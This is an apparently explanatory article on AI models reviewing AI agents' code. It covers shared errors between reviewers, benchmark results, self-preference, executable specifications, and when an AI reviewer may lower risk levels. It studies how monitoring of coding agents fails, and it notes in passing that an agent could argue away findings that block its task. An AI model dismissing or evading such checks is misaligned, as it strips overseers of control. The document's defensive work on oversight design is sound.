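3. It can therefore only judge whether the code looks right, and a mistake that both models would make looks right to both.

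If all three hold, the reviewer tends to accept the mistakes the author made, so its approval is weak evidence. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) makes this argument, stating that "the review checks code against itself, not against intent."

There is good evidence that models make many of the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, and the more accurate models had more errors in common.

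Coding agents show a similar pattern. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten models 280 chains of 20 coding requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request built on the code the agent had left after the previous one, and hidden tests checked the result. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures fell on the same request 45 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent if the failures had been independent. Similar training may not fully explain this, since unclear or difficult requests can cause failures regardless of training.

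One of these failures involves both shared errors and missing intent. In cleo, a library for command-line programs, one request was for three labels that would each register a function as a command when a programmer attached them to it. The next request was to make the three labels work together on one function. GPT-5.6 Sol, which no longer had the earlier request, looked through the history and concluded that it had no earlier behaviour to preserve. It redesigned two of the labels so that they no longer registered anything by themselves. It submitted the change after the visible tests for that part of the program passed, but the change broke two hidden tests. Four other models broke the same two tests. A reviewer without the earlier request would have had the same reason to approve the change. But the remaining five models got it right, so the choice of reviewer could have mattered.

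The reviewer often has some statement of intent, since a pull request has a description and sometimes a link to the original request. But if the agent misread the task, its description will repeat the misreading. The user's own request won't contain that error, which is a reason to pass it to the reviewer unedited.

Zietsman tested the argument on small Python functions with one planted bug each. Reviewers read each function five times without being told what it should do. Claude found textbook bugs, such as an off-by-one error in splitting a list into pages, in every run. It did less well on five bugs that broke the conventions of a particular industry, finding three in every run and a fourth in four of the five runs. It never found the fifth, in which a function estimated interest rates along a straight line where bond traders use a logarithmic scale.

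Zietsman then gave five more industry bugs to four reviewers. The table shows in how many of five runs each reviewer found the bug.

| Bug | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves swapped between jet and piston engines | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong boundary for the natural gas industry's day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Diagnosis code in a position the coding rules forbid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
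| Wrong check digit for ship numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Claude and GPT-5.4 both missed the swapped fuel reserves, and Claude identified the swapped values as the official rule in all five runs. Gemini had the correct rule, so adding it as a second reviewer would have caught the bug. More reviewers of this kind would not have caught the bug involving diagnosis codes, because none of the four models had the rule. Amazon Q ran on a slightly older Claude model but missed a bug that Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught every time, so model family is only a rough guide to which errors two models share.

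The experiments are tiny and use bugs chosen to test the argument. They show that reviewers can share gaps in their knowledge, but don't measure how often a model overlooks the mistakes it makes in ordinary work.

### Measuring shared misses

How much a second checker adds depends on how often it misses the same defects as the first. Suppose checker A misses a share m₁ of all defective changes and checker B misses a share m₂. The error correlation φ (phi) is the ordinary correlation between "A missed it" and "B missed it" across those changes. It gives the share that both miss:

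P(both miss) = m₁·m₂ + φ·√(m₁(1−m₁)·m₂(1−m₂))

The first term is what independent checkers would miss together, and the second is the penalty for shared errors. If each misses 30 percent, the square root is 0.21. Independent checkers jointly miss 9 percent, and checkers with a φ of 0.64 jointly miss 0.09 + 0.64 × 0.21, or about 22 percent. For 1,000 defective changes:

| | φ = 0 | φ = 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
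| Both miss | 90 | 224 |
| Exactly one misses | 420 | 152 |
| Neither misses | 490 | 624 |

If A and B miss defects independently, adding B cuts the misses from 300 to 90. If their misses are correlated with a φ of 0.64, adding B cuts them only to 224, because B also misses about three-quarters of the defects that A misses.

A team can calculate φ from its own tests. If both checkers miss a defects, only A misses b, only B misses c and both catch d, then

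φ = (ad − bc) / √((a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d))

Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, measured φ for three small open models. Qwen2.5-7B repeatedly revised solutions to 30 short programming tasks, producing 2,700 revisions. The judges were Qwen2.5-7B in a fresh session, the larger Qwen2.5-14B, and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, from another company. Gao and colleagues set the thresholds so that each judge accepted 70 percent of the revisions. Among the wrong revisions, φ was 0.64 for the two Qwen models and 0.02 for Qwen2.5-14B and DeepSeek.

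These estimates are very uncertain because there were only 30 tasks. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.94 for the Qwen pair and from −0.23 to 0.27 for the mixed pair. φ also depends on the threshold. When the judges accepted 75 percent of the revisions, all three pairs shared more misses than would be expected if their misses were independent.

The mixed pair had a low φ, but it also included a much worse judge, DeepSeek. By a rough calculation from the published rates, DeepSeek accepted about 56 percent of the wrong revisions, compared with about 12 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 10 percent for Qwen2.5-14B. By the formula, both judges would miss about 7 percent of wrong revisions in the Qwen pair and 6 percent in the mixed pair. Although DeepSeek's judgments were nearly independent, adding it would have caught hardly more wrong revisions than adding a second Qwen model.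 It would also have raised many more false alarms, since DeepSeek rejected about a quarter of the correct revisions and the Qwen models only 4 or 5 percent.

Values of φ are also hard to compare when one checker is much better than the other. φ can reach 1 only if both miss the same number of defects. With miss rates of 10 and 56 percent, it can't go above about 0.29, even if the worse checker misses every defect that the better one misses. A team should therefore look at the joint misses and the false alarms as well as φ.

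φ describes two reviewers, and it doesn't answer whether a reviewer overlooks the author's errors. The author can't go into the formula as one of the checkers, because it missed every defect in the code it submitted. To test for a blind spot, a team has to compare how often a reviewer misses defects in its own model's code and in code by other models. Two reviewers can have a φ of zero and still both do badly on a particular author's code.

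### BOBA-Bench's review experiment

In November 2026, Cuadron and Gupta of Amazon published the largest test of models reviewing each other's code. For each of ten models, they paired each of 109 wrong implementations with a correct one that the same model wrote for the same request. Every model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations, for a total of 21,800 reviews.

Each reviewer worked in a fresh copy of the project, without knowing who had written the code. It could make up to 60 model calls and write and run its own tests. It had to accept the code, reject it or abstain. The paper's description of the review protocol doesn't state whether reviewers received the written request. If they didn't, reviewers who have the request might do better.

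| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Youden's J | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 | 9.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 | 6.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 | 4.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 0.01 | 3.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | −0.02 | 3.7% |
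| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 | 8.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 | 8.3% |

A reviewer told a pair apart if it rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one. Undecided reviews count as neither accepting nor rejecting, so J can't always be calculated from the first two columns.

Seven models were lenient and accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong code. The three GPT models were strict and rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct code, but they were no better at telling wrong code from correct code. GPT-6 Astra rejected about 60 percent of the wrong implementations and 58 percent of the correct ones, so its rejections were almost no help in identifying wrong code. It gave both versions the same verdict in about five out of six pairs, so its verdicts must have depended mostly on something the two versions shared, such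 as the request or the author's style.

Opus 5.5 was the only reviewer with a J above 0.1. If 100 of 1,000 changes were wrong, at the same rates it would flag 23 of them and miss the other 77. It would also flag 70 of the 900 sound changes.

The reviewers' tests didn't help much either. In 94 to 98 percent of reviews, the model wrote tests that ran the code, but those tests failed the wrong version and passed the correct one in at most 13 percent of pairs.

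These results look much worse than those from CRBugBench, where Opus 5 found 64 percent of the overlooked bugs, but CRBugBench gave a reviewer credit for a single matching finding. BOBA-Bench asked for a verdict and gave no credit to a reviewer that mentioned a problem but accepted the code.

The wrong implementations were also hard cases, because 59 percent of the submissions that failed the hidden tests had followed a clean run of the agents' own tests. The agents ran tests before 97 percent of all their submissions, but those that followed a clean run still failed 8.3 percent of the time, against 8.6 percent for all submissions. In 44 percent of the chains that went wrong, the first failure broke something outside the request that had worked before, usually behaviour that the same agent had added a few requests earlier.

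Some of the labels may count a reviewer's reasonable decision as a mistake. One judge model examined 4,787 failed requests from the main experiment, and a second re-ran the 1,733 that the first had suspected were the benchmark's fault or had left unexplained. The second concluded that in 795 of these, a hidden test was stricter than the written request or conflicted with it. If the wrong code in the review experiment includes similar cases, it was reasonable to accept the code in those cases. Code that passed every hidden test can also contain a defect that no test covers, and a strict reviewer would be right to reject it. Still, these problems would have to affect a large share of the pairs to make a good reviewer look poor.

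A team reviewing this kind of code shouldn't give much weight to an AI reviewer's acceptance. The same goes for a strict reviewer's rejections, unless they come with evidence that a person or program can check, such as a failing test and the requirement it tests.

### Whether models favour their own code

A reviewer might also accept code written by the same model more readily because it favors that model's style. Unlike a shared blind spot, which makes the reviewer miss particular errors and so accept more of the model's incorrect code, this self-preference makes it accept more of the correct code too.

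All three GPT reviewers in BOBA-Bench accepted their own code more often than other models' code, whether it was correct or wrong. They accepted 68 to 82 percent of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37 to 52 percent of other models'. They rejected 14 to 34 percent of their own correct code, compared with 45 to 61 percent of other models'. Blind spots alone can't explain the difference on correct code. Opus 5.5 accepted 91 percent of its own wrong code and 75 percent of other models'. The differences on wrong code were 4 or 5 points for GLM-5.3 and Opus 5, and for the other four reviewers they could be due to chance.

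The reviewers didn't know who had written the code, but they could have responded to its style. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) tested whether models recognise their own code, using short Python functions by models including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Five models did little better than guessing when asked whether a single function was their own, with a balanced accuracy of 49 to 58 percent. When they had to pick their own function from a pair, most chose the longer one, so models that wrote long code seemed to recognise it, while those that wrote short code usually picked the other model's function.

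A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Barkhordar and Thapa point to earlier work by Davidson and colleagues on text, in which models that seemed to recognise their own answers were picking the ones they judged best. To separate preference from quality, they had two models each write a function and then judge both functions with the authorship hidden. If both models favour the same function, their shared opinion of its quality cancels out, leaving each model's extra preference for its own work. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly showed such a preference.

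That preference disappeared after a program removed the comments, docstrings (built-in descriptions) and type annotations from both functions and gave the local variables neutral names. The functions passed as many tests as before. The study covers short functions, mostly written by smaller models, and compares them in pairs, whereas a reviewer of a pull request usually sees only one version. It doesn't show that style explains why the GPT reviewers were lenient, because Cuadron and Gupta didn't repeat their reviews on code with the style removed.

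A team can run that test by having the reviewer judge a sample of past changes in their original form and again after the same clean-up. If its verdicts on code written by its own model change much more than its verdicts on other code, style is probably affecting them. The clean-up is less suitable for everyday reviews because it removes comments, which also explain what the code is for, and it wouldn't remove a blind spot.

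### What a second model adds

Song's October 2026 experiment most directly compares a second opinion from the same model with one from a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, it planted five errors in each, 150 in all. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models then reviewed the work in fresh sessions, and a program matched their findings to the planted errors.

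| Two reviews of each piece | Planted errors found by at least one |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on the same 145 errors | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more of the errors than two reviews by Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from about 7 to 22 points. But its lead over two reviews by GPT-5.4 was only 4 points and could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer, in which case replacing Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4 would have worked about as well as using both. The result also depended on which Opus 4.6 run was in the mixed pair. That run found 56 errors by itself and the GPT-5.4 run found 64, while the other two Opus 4.6 runs found only 37 and 29.

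The two models tended to miss the same errors. In the mixed pair, both found 35 of the errors, Opus 4.6 alone found 21, GPT-5.4 alone found 29, and neither found 65. Independent reviewers with the same miss rates would both have missed about 54. The formula gives a φ of about 0.31.

On the ten code modules alone, the other model, GPT-5.4, scored lower than Opus 4.6. With the same prompt, its reviews had an F1 of 29.8 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 reached 37.2 percent when it also saw the original request. Its overall advantage came from the tutorials. Ten modules are too few for a firm conclusion either way.

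Planted errors are also a poor test of the shared-error argument. Opus 4.6 inserted all 150 on purpose, so the list would leave out its real blind spots, which are mistakes it can't detect. A different reviewer could therefore help more in practice than this experiment suggests. With only one author model, the experiment also can't separate a general difference in skill from an advantage on that author's code.

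BOBA-Bench avoids that problem because all ten models acted as both author and reviewer, and its errors arose naturally. Opus 5.5 caught at most 9 percent of its own wrong code, but up to 25 percent of other models' wrong code. That is a good reason not to rely on Opus 5.5 to check itself. But using Opus 5 as the reviewer instead might help little, since it caught only about 12 percent of other models' wrong code. A team that uses its best model as the author may have no equally good reviewer left. It should compare the available reviewers on real defects from its own agent changes, because a model from a different company won't necessarily judge code well or make errors independent of the author's.

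### Specifications as an independent reference

Even a very different model can't know a requirement that nobody has told it. Zietsman therefore proposes executable specifications, which state the required behaviour in a form that a program can run as a test. Each one gives a starting situation, an action and the result that must follow. For the query change, it could read:

> Given that customers A and B each have an invoice numbered 1001,
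> when a user at customer A searches for 1001,
> then the results contain A's invoice and nothing from B.

The query change fails this test every time, no matter who wrote the code or how convincing its description is. In Zietsman's scheme, a team writes the specifications first and runs them automatically. AI reviewers then look only at what the specifications can't cover, such as the structure of the code.

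BOBA-Bench gives some idea of how much an independent check helps, because its hidden tests acted as one. In one version of the experiment, after every failed request, the agent was told that verification had failed and got one chance to repair its work. The share of chains that ended with all tests passing rose from 51 to 59 percent on average. More detailed feedback helped more, and for two models, one round that named the failing tests achieved about as much as three rounds of the bare message. The repairs also broke working behaviour in some chains, so a team should rerun all the tests after each repair.

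Each check took 16 to 17 seconds and cost about a tenth of a cent in computing, by Cuadron and Gupta's estimate. The estimate excludes the cost of writing and maintaining the tests, which is most of the difficulty.

**Someone has to know a requirement to specify it.** Zietsman's specifications caught every planted bug, but their author knew where the bugs were. A team writing specifications for the search page might cover sorting, spelling and empty results but not think to test with a second customer.

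**A model may write tests that don't match what the code is supposed to do.** If the same agent writes the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can end up in both. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites from the written request alone. Depending on the model, only 30 to 56 percent of the suites accepted the developers' correct code, and the rest would have blocked a sound change. The suites rejected 13 to 84 percent of the wrong implementations, though those figures come from only 7 to 20 projects per model.

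**Written requests leave things out.** For BOBA-Bench, language models wrote each request with access to the hidden tests. Three other models then checked whether the requests covered everything needed to pass the tests, and all three approved only 75 percent of them at the first attempt. Busy developers with no tests to work from probably leave out more.

Models can also do more without a specification than the shared-error argument implies. Claude found all of Zietsman's textbook bugs, and models in other tests found many real ones. A specification is most useful for rules particular to a business or product, which a model can't learn from public code.

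Plain text can also serve as a reference. When Zietsman first ran the test with industry conventions, the comments in the code happened to state the correct rules, and Claude compared the code with them. Zietsman had to remove the rules to test review without a reference. For a team that isn't ready to write executable specifications, a short list of rules in the reviewer's instructions is therefore an easy way to start. The reviewer may still misread a rule or apply it inconsistently, so rules that protect money or private data are worth writing tests for.

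Whatever its form, the reference helps only if it doesn't come from the agent's own reading of the task. A model can draft the tests, but someone who knows the requirement should approve them before the agent starts work, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit them. For the search helper, a developer who knows that customers' data must stay separate can write the two-customer test once, and every later edit to the helper has to pass it.

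## Combining the rule score and the model's opinion

Most changes reach review without a test that can show whether they are correct, so a team must rely on a rule score and a model's opinion, which can conflict. The earlier rubric rated the harmless rename high and the query change, which exposes customers' data, low. A model reviewer that traced the callers would reverse both ratings. How the team combines the two checks determines which of these changes a person reads.

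### Taking the higher level

GitLab's design sets the final risk level of a merge request with one formula:

final level = max(rubric level, domain floor)

Here "max" means the higher of the two, and the rubric level comes from the weighted signals. A change that scores medium on the rubric and alters a database migration is rated high, because high is the floor for migrations. If it also touches payments, it is rated critical.

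A team can add the model's opinion as a third term: max(rule level, floor, model level). Suppose the model judges all three of the earlier changes correctly, and the session change is sound:

| Change | Rule level, with floor | Model's level | Higher of the two | Lower of the two, but never below a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rename | High | Low | High | Low |
| The session change | High (floor) | Low | High | High |
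| The query change | Low | Critical | Critical | Low |

Taking the higher of the two levels stops the leak, but a reviewer still spends an hour on the rename. The lower level would save that hour but let the leak through, even though the model found it.

The formula is easy to explain, since a reviewer can trace every final level to the check or floor that set it. Its main drawback is extra reading, because it keeps every false alarm from either check. It also works only if "high" means about the same thing in both checks. If the model rated half of all changes high, half of them would go to a person, whatever the rules found.

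A team can also require a change to pass both checks before it can skip human review. If each check gives only a pass or a fail, this has the same effect as taking the higher level. If the checks give scores, the team can set a separate threshold for each, such as a rule score below 3 and no "important" finding from the model. Meta's RADAR uses this kind of gate with more than two checks.

### What happens to 1,000 changes

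Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes, of which 50 are defective. The rules flag 60 percent of the defective changes and 20 percent of the sound ones. The model flags 50 percent and 10 percent, respectively.

If the errors are independent, both checks miss 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent, of the defective changes. Flagging a change when either check flags it therefore catches 40 of the 50 defective changes. It also flags 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28 percent, of the 950 sound changes, which is 266 false alarms. Flagging a change only when both checks flag it catches 15 defective changes, with 19 false alarms.

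| A person reads the change if | Changes to read | Defective changes flagged | False alarms | Defective changes among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rules flag it | 220 | 30 | 190 | 20 of 780 (2.6%) |
| The model flags it | 120 | 25 | 95 | 25 of 880 (2.8%) |
| Either flags it | 306 | 40 | 266 | 10 of 694 (1.4%) |
| Both flag it | 34 | 15 | 19 | 35 of 966 (3.6%) |

The last column matters most if nobody reads the unflagged changes closely. With no checks, 5 percent of changes would be defective. Flagging a change when either check marks it as risky lowers the defect rate among unflagged changes to 1.4 percent, about half the rate with the rules alone. Flagging a change only when both checks mark it as risky gives the most precise flags, with 44 percent correct, but misses more defects than either check alone.

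Flagging a change when either the rule score or the model considers it risky catches 10 more defective changes than the rules alone and requires 86 more human reviews, or about 9 for each extra defective change caught.

Catching each additional defect takes more reviews if the checks tend to miss the same defects. With an error correlation (φ) of 0.5, the joint-miss formula from the previous section gives a shared miss rate of 32 percent instead of 20 percent. Flagging on either check then catches about 34 defective changes and misses 16. If the false alarms stay independent, the team does about 80 extra reviews to catch 4 more defects, or roughly 20 reviews per defect. That may be worthwhile for payment code but not for an internal dashboard.

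All these figures assume that a person who reads a flagged change will notice the defect. Human reviewers miss some defects, so the real benefit is smaller.

### Averaging the two scores

Averaging the two scores handles the most important disagreements badly. The rubric's maximum is 10 points, so suppose the model also rates risk from 0 to 10. The rename scores 7 from the rules and 0 from the model, for an average of 3.5. The query change scores 0 and 10, for an average of 5. Both averages fall in the medium band, so a harmless edit and a data leak get the same risk level. A specific, serious finding shouldn't count for half as much just because the change is short.

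The model's number also has no fixed scale, as the earlier evidence on stated confidence showed, so the average can shift when the team changes the prompt or the model.

A team that knows how often each check is right can combine the verdicts by multiplying odds. In the example, the odds that a change is defective start at 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A flag from the rules is three times as common on defective changes as on sound ones (60 percent against 20), so it multiplies the odds by 3. A flag from the model multiplies them by 5. If both flag a change, the odds are 15 to 19, a probability of 44 percent.

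The multiplication counts the same evidence twice if the checks make the same errors. A logistic regression fitted to past outcomes, with both verdicts as inputs, can correct for this, but it needs enough known defects to estimate the weights. Even then, the floors should stay outside the calculation.

### Letting the model only comment

Under the most cautious arrangement, the model posts its findings and a person makes every decision. Anthropic's guide to AI in the review loop recommends a strict version of this, in which every path in the repository has a human owner and no change merges without that owner's approval. The team also cancels approvals when new commits arrive and keeps the owners' credentials away from agents. GitLab's planned risk level is also advisory, and the first stage of the design doesn't use it to block or approve merge requests.

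A wrong comment can waste a reviewer's time, but it can't by itself cause a bad change to be merged. A person must still read everything, so the team gains quality but little speed. The model's review can also affect the decision indirectly, because a hurried reviewer may only skim a change if the model found no problems.

GitHub's Copilot reviewer works this way by default, but an administrator can change that. Its reviews are comments, and GitHub's documentation states that they don't count towards the approvals a pull request needs. Since September 2026, each review has also included an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), that assessment doesn't count towards a merge either.

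Administrators can, however, let Copilot submit an approval that counts toward the required number. In a repository that requires only one approval, Copilot's could then be enough. Administrators can limit the file paths that Copilot may approve, which works as a floor for all other files. GitHub cancels Copilot's approval when someone adds commits, as it does with a human reviewer's.

### Calling the model on only some changes

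A team can also use the rule score to choose which changes the model reviews, depending on how it combines the two checks. If a flag from either check sends a change to a person, the model can affect the outcome only for the 780 changes that the rules passed. If both checks must flag a change before it goes to a person, the model can affect the outcome only for the 220 that the rules flagged. At $20 a review, it would cost $20,000 to review all 1,000 changes, $15,600 to review the 780, and $4,400 to review the 220.

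The cheapest option spends money only on the changes that look most dangerous, so the model never reviews the 20 defective changes that the rules missed, including the query change, which scored 0. Sending the model only changes with borderline scores leaves the same gap. Reviewing a random sample of low-scoring changes helps a team estimate how many defective changes it is missing, but catches few of them. A tenth of the 780 low-scoring changes would contain about two defective ones, and the model would flag one of them.

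Using a cheaper reviewer for low scores and a thorough one for high scores avoids the gap. Cloudflare's thresholds work similarly. The thorough reviews are useful even when they can't change the risk level, because they give the person reading a high-risk change specific places to look.

### Letting rules choose what the model examines

Fixed rules can also direct the review itself. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCodeReview*, describe an open-source tool, developed by Alibaba and university researchers, that restricts the model at three points:

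1. Rules choose the files and the criteria. They drop binary files, generated code and test fixtures, then match each remaining path to a written checklist. A project's own checklist takes priority over the built-in one for that file type.
2. A separate agent reviews each file. It can search the repository, but only with six tools whose output is limited, such as a file reader that returns at most 500 lines.
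3. Another model call looks for comments that the diff contradicts and deletes them. It can't add any. It sees only the diff, so it leaves alone any claim about code elsewhere.

For the query change, the agent assigned to the helper could search for the helper's callers and report the one that doesn't filter by customer. The final filter would keep that comment because nothing in the diff disproves it.

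Li and colleagues compared the tool with the review commands in Claude Code and Codex on AACR-Bench, a benchmark of expert-checked comments from 200 pull requests. The table gives the results for three of the six models.

| Model | Review tool | Recall | Precision | F1 | Time per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenCodeReview | 20.0% | 33.9% | 25.1% | 1 min 23 s |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 28.9% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 13 min 6 s |
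| Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenCodeReview | 11.7% | 37.8% | 17.9% | 1 min 6 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 12.7% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 5 min 38 s |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenCodeReview | 15.5% | 32.1% | 21.0% | 2 min 51 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 4.9% | 27.8% | 8.4% | 2 min 58 s |

With Opus 4.6, OpenCodeReview wrote about 4 comments per pull request, compared with about 30 for Claude Code, and used about a fifteenth of the tokens. But Claude Code found more of the known issues with all five models that ran on both tools. OpenCodeReview's lower recall matters for a team worried about misses, and even its best configuration found only a fifth of the issues. Precision is probably somewhat higher than measured for every tool, because a correct comment counts as wrong if the experts hadn't listed the issue.

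The comparison doesn't show how much the rules contributed, because Li and colleagues didn't test the tool with one component removed at a time. They also argue that fixed file selection makes reviews more repeatable. This is plausible, but they repeated only the scoring of the comments, not the reviews.

Rules that choose what to examine can save money, but they can also cause defects to be missed. OpenCodeReview skips any file whose diff would fill more than 80 percent of the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. A team should send skipped files to a person for review, since the absence of comments on a skipped file is not evidence that it is safe. GitLab plans a less restrictive approach that recommends specialised agents based on the sensitive areas a change touches.

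### Whether the model may lower a risk level

These designs differ in whether the model can cancel a human review that the rules require. A model that can only raise the risk rating can add a review but never cancel one, which gives the "either" row in the 1,000-change table. A model that can only lower the rating gives the "both" row. If the model can raise and lower the rating without limits, its verdict decides every case regardless of the rule score.

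The argument for letting the model lower scores is that it would save reviewers time. If the model can only raise scores, the number of changes to read grows from 220 to 306, and the team probably added a model because it already had too much to read. A model should be able to clear a change like the rename. Reviewers who read many such changes without finding a problem may also pay less attention to the next one.

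The argument against letting the model lower the rule score is that overlooking a defect then cancels a review that would have happened, whereas a model that can only raise the score leaves the change where the rules put it. In the example, lowering avoids 186 reviews but also clears 15 of the 30 defective changes that the rules had caught.

The real number depends on the model and the code. Claude Opus 5 missed about 36 percent of the overlooked bugs in CRBugBench, and a model with that miss rate would clear 11 of the 30. The most discerning reviewer in BOBA-Bench accepted 77 percent of wrong code, which would mean clearing 23.

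A model that tends to miss the same defects as the rules is a poor choice for raising risk levels but a safer one for lowering them. With a φ of 0.5 between their misses, the model flags about 21 of the 30 defective changes that the rules caught, so letting it lower levels clears only 9 of them, instead of the 15 it would clear if the misses were independent.

Lowering a risk level takes more evidence than raising one, because the model has to establish that nothing goes wrong anywhere. Text supplied by the change's author can also sway the model, which is a reason to set minimum risk levels that the model cannot override.

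A team can allow lowering within limits. Suppose floors account for 120 of the 220 changes that the rules flagged, including 20 of the 30 defective ones, and the model may clear only the other 100. It may also raise any change that the rules passed. If errors are independent:

| | Defective changes flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Floors, which the model can't lower | 20 | 100 |
| Other rule flags that the model confirms | 5 | 9 |
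| Changes that only the model flags | 10 | 76 |
| Total | 35 | 185 |

The team reads 220 changes, the same number as with the rules alone, but catches 35 defective ones instead of 30. With a φ of 0.5, it catches only about one more than with the rules alone, while reading slightly fewer changes. The benefit therefore depends on whether the model finds defects that the rules miss, which the team has to measure.

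The team could reduce the risk further by letting the model's opinion move a change to a lighter human review, but not to none. For the rename, the team could also require proof, such as the script that restores the old name. If the script finds a difference, the level stays high regardless of the model's opinion. The safest way to start is to let the model only raise the level. The team can then let it lower the level for one category at a time, after a trial in observe-only mode.

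### When the two disagree

In the example, the checks disagree on 272 of the 1,000 changes. A disagreement is more informative if the team knows how often each kind turns out to be a defect:

| Verdicts | Changes, if errors are independent | Defective, if errors are independent | Defective, if φ = 0.5 for misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag it | 34 | 44% | 53% |
| Only the model flags it | 86 | 12% | 5% |
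| Only the rules flag it | 186 | 8% | 5% |
| Neither flags it | 694 | 1.4% | 2.3% |

Reviewers should look first at changes that both checks flag, whether or not the checks tend to miss the same defects. If they do, a change that only one check flags is about as likely to be defective as any other change, so the reviewer needs to know why the check flagged it.

If only the model flags a change, the team should ask the model for a specific defect and, where possible, a test that exposes it. For the query change, that is the two-customer test. If the test fails, the author can fix the code before anyone else reviews it. A finding that is hard to test, such as a migration that might lock a large table, should go to someone who knows the system.

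If only the rules flag a change, the next step depends on why they flagged it. If a floor applies, the change goes to a person regardless of the model's opinion. If the points came from the change's size, someone can use the model or a script to check something narrower, such as whether any behaviour changed.

Sending every disagreement to a person has limits too. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that developers approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people blocked only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, while the company's automatic classifier blocked 89 percent. Approving a command is a much quicker decision than reviewing a code change, and Anthropic has an interest in the classifier's success. Still, people who see many similar requests may approve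 nearly all of them, so a team should send them few cases and make each one easy to judge.

The reviewer should see the two levels separately, because a single merged level hides the disagreement. For the query change, a useful summary would be:

- **Rule level: low.** Six lines changed, a test included, no sensitive path.
- **Model level: critical.** The edit deletes the customer filter, and the invoice search calls this helper without a filter of its own. One customer can see another's invoices.
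- **Evidence:** a test with two customers fails on this version.
- **Not checked:** whether the production database restricts rows by customer.

From the last line, the reviewer can see which question to ask an administrator. GitLab's design presents borderline ratings differently from clear ones. The assessment runs only once, so the design also shows which version of the change was assessed and how many commits have arrived since. Running once is acceptable for advice, but an assessment that can approve a change has to run again on the new code.

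Someone must also be able to overrule the result. GitLab plans to let a person change the risk level if they give a written reason, and to record the correction as data for improving the ratings. If an agent wrote the code change, a person should decide whether to dismiss a finding, because the agent can always produce a reason to dismiss one that keeps it from finishing its task.

### How Claude Approvals works

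Anthropic introduced Claude Ship, a set of agents for GitHub repositories, on November 23, 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) describes its three parts. Code Review, covered earlier, looks for bugs. PR Steward, in beta, repairs failed checks and responds to review comments, but can't approve or merge changes. Claude Approvals, also in beta, decides whether a change needs human review.

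The team writes its approval policy in plain language and stores it as a file in the repository. Claude Approvals becomes active once the file is on the default branch, usually the main version of the code, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*. The policy can rely on Code Review's findings or on classifiers, which are questions about the change that the team writes in plain language and a model answers. Claude then approves the change or sends it to a person. Spargo's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* adds that a team can choose whether the change's author counts as one of the required human approvers.

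GitHub's existing branch protection and required checks still apply. A change can merge without human action if it passes them, the policy allows it, and the team has turned on GitHub's automatic merging. Claude Approvals has no base charge, but a policy that relies on Code Review triggers a paid review, even in observe-only mode.

A policy can express most of the combinations above. For example, it could approve documentation edits with no important findings and require human review for anything involving payments. But a plain-language rule about payments works only if the model recognises payment code, so it isn't a strict floor. A team should set its floors in GitHub's settings by requiring human owners to approve changes to sensitive paths, including the policy file. It can also make its rule scorer a required check, so that a change must pass both the policy and the scorer.

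Anthropic uses a layered version for Claude Code's own code. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of an October 2026 Anthropic post, describes a classifier that reads each change and rates its risk as low, medium or high. Low-risk changes, such as documentation and additions that a switch can turn off, need no human approval if the automated reviews pass. Medium-risk changes need one approval and high-risk changes need two.

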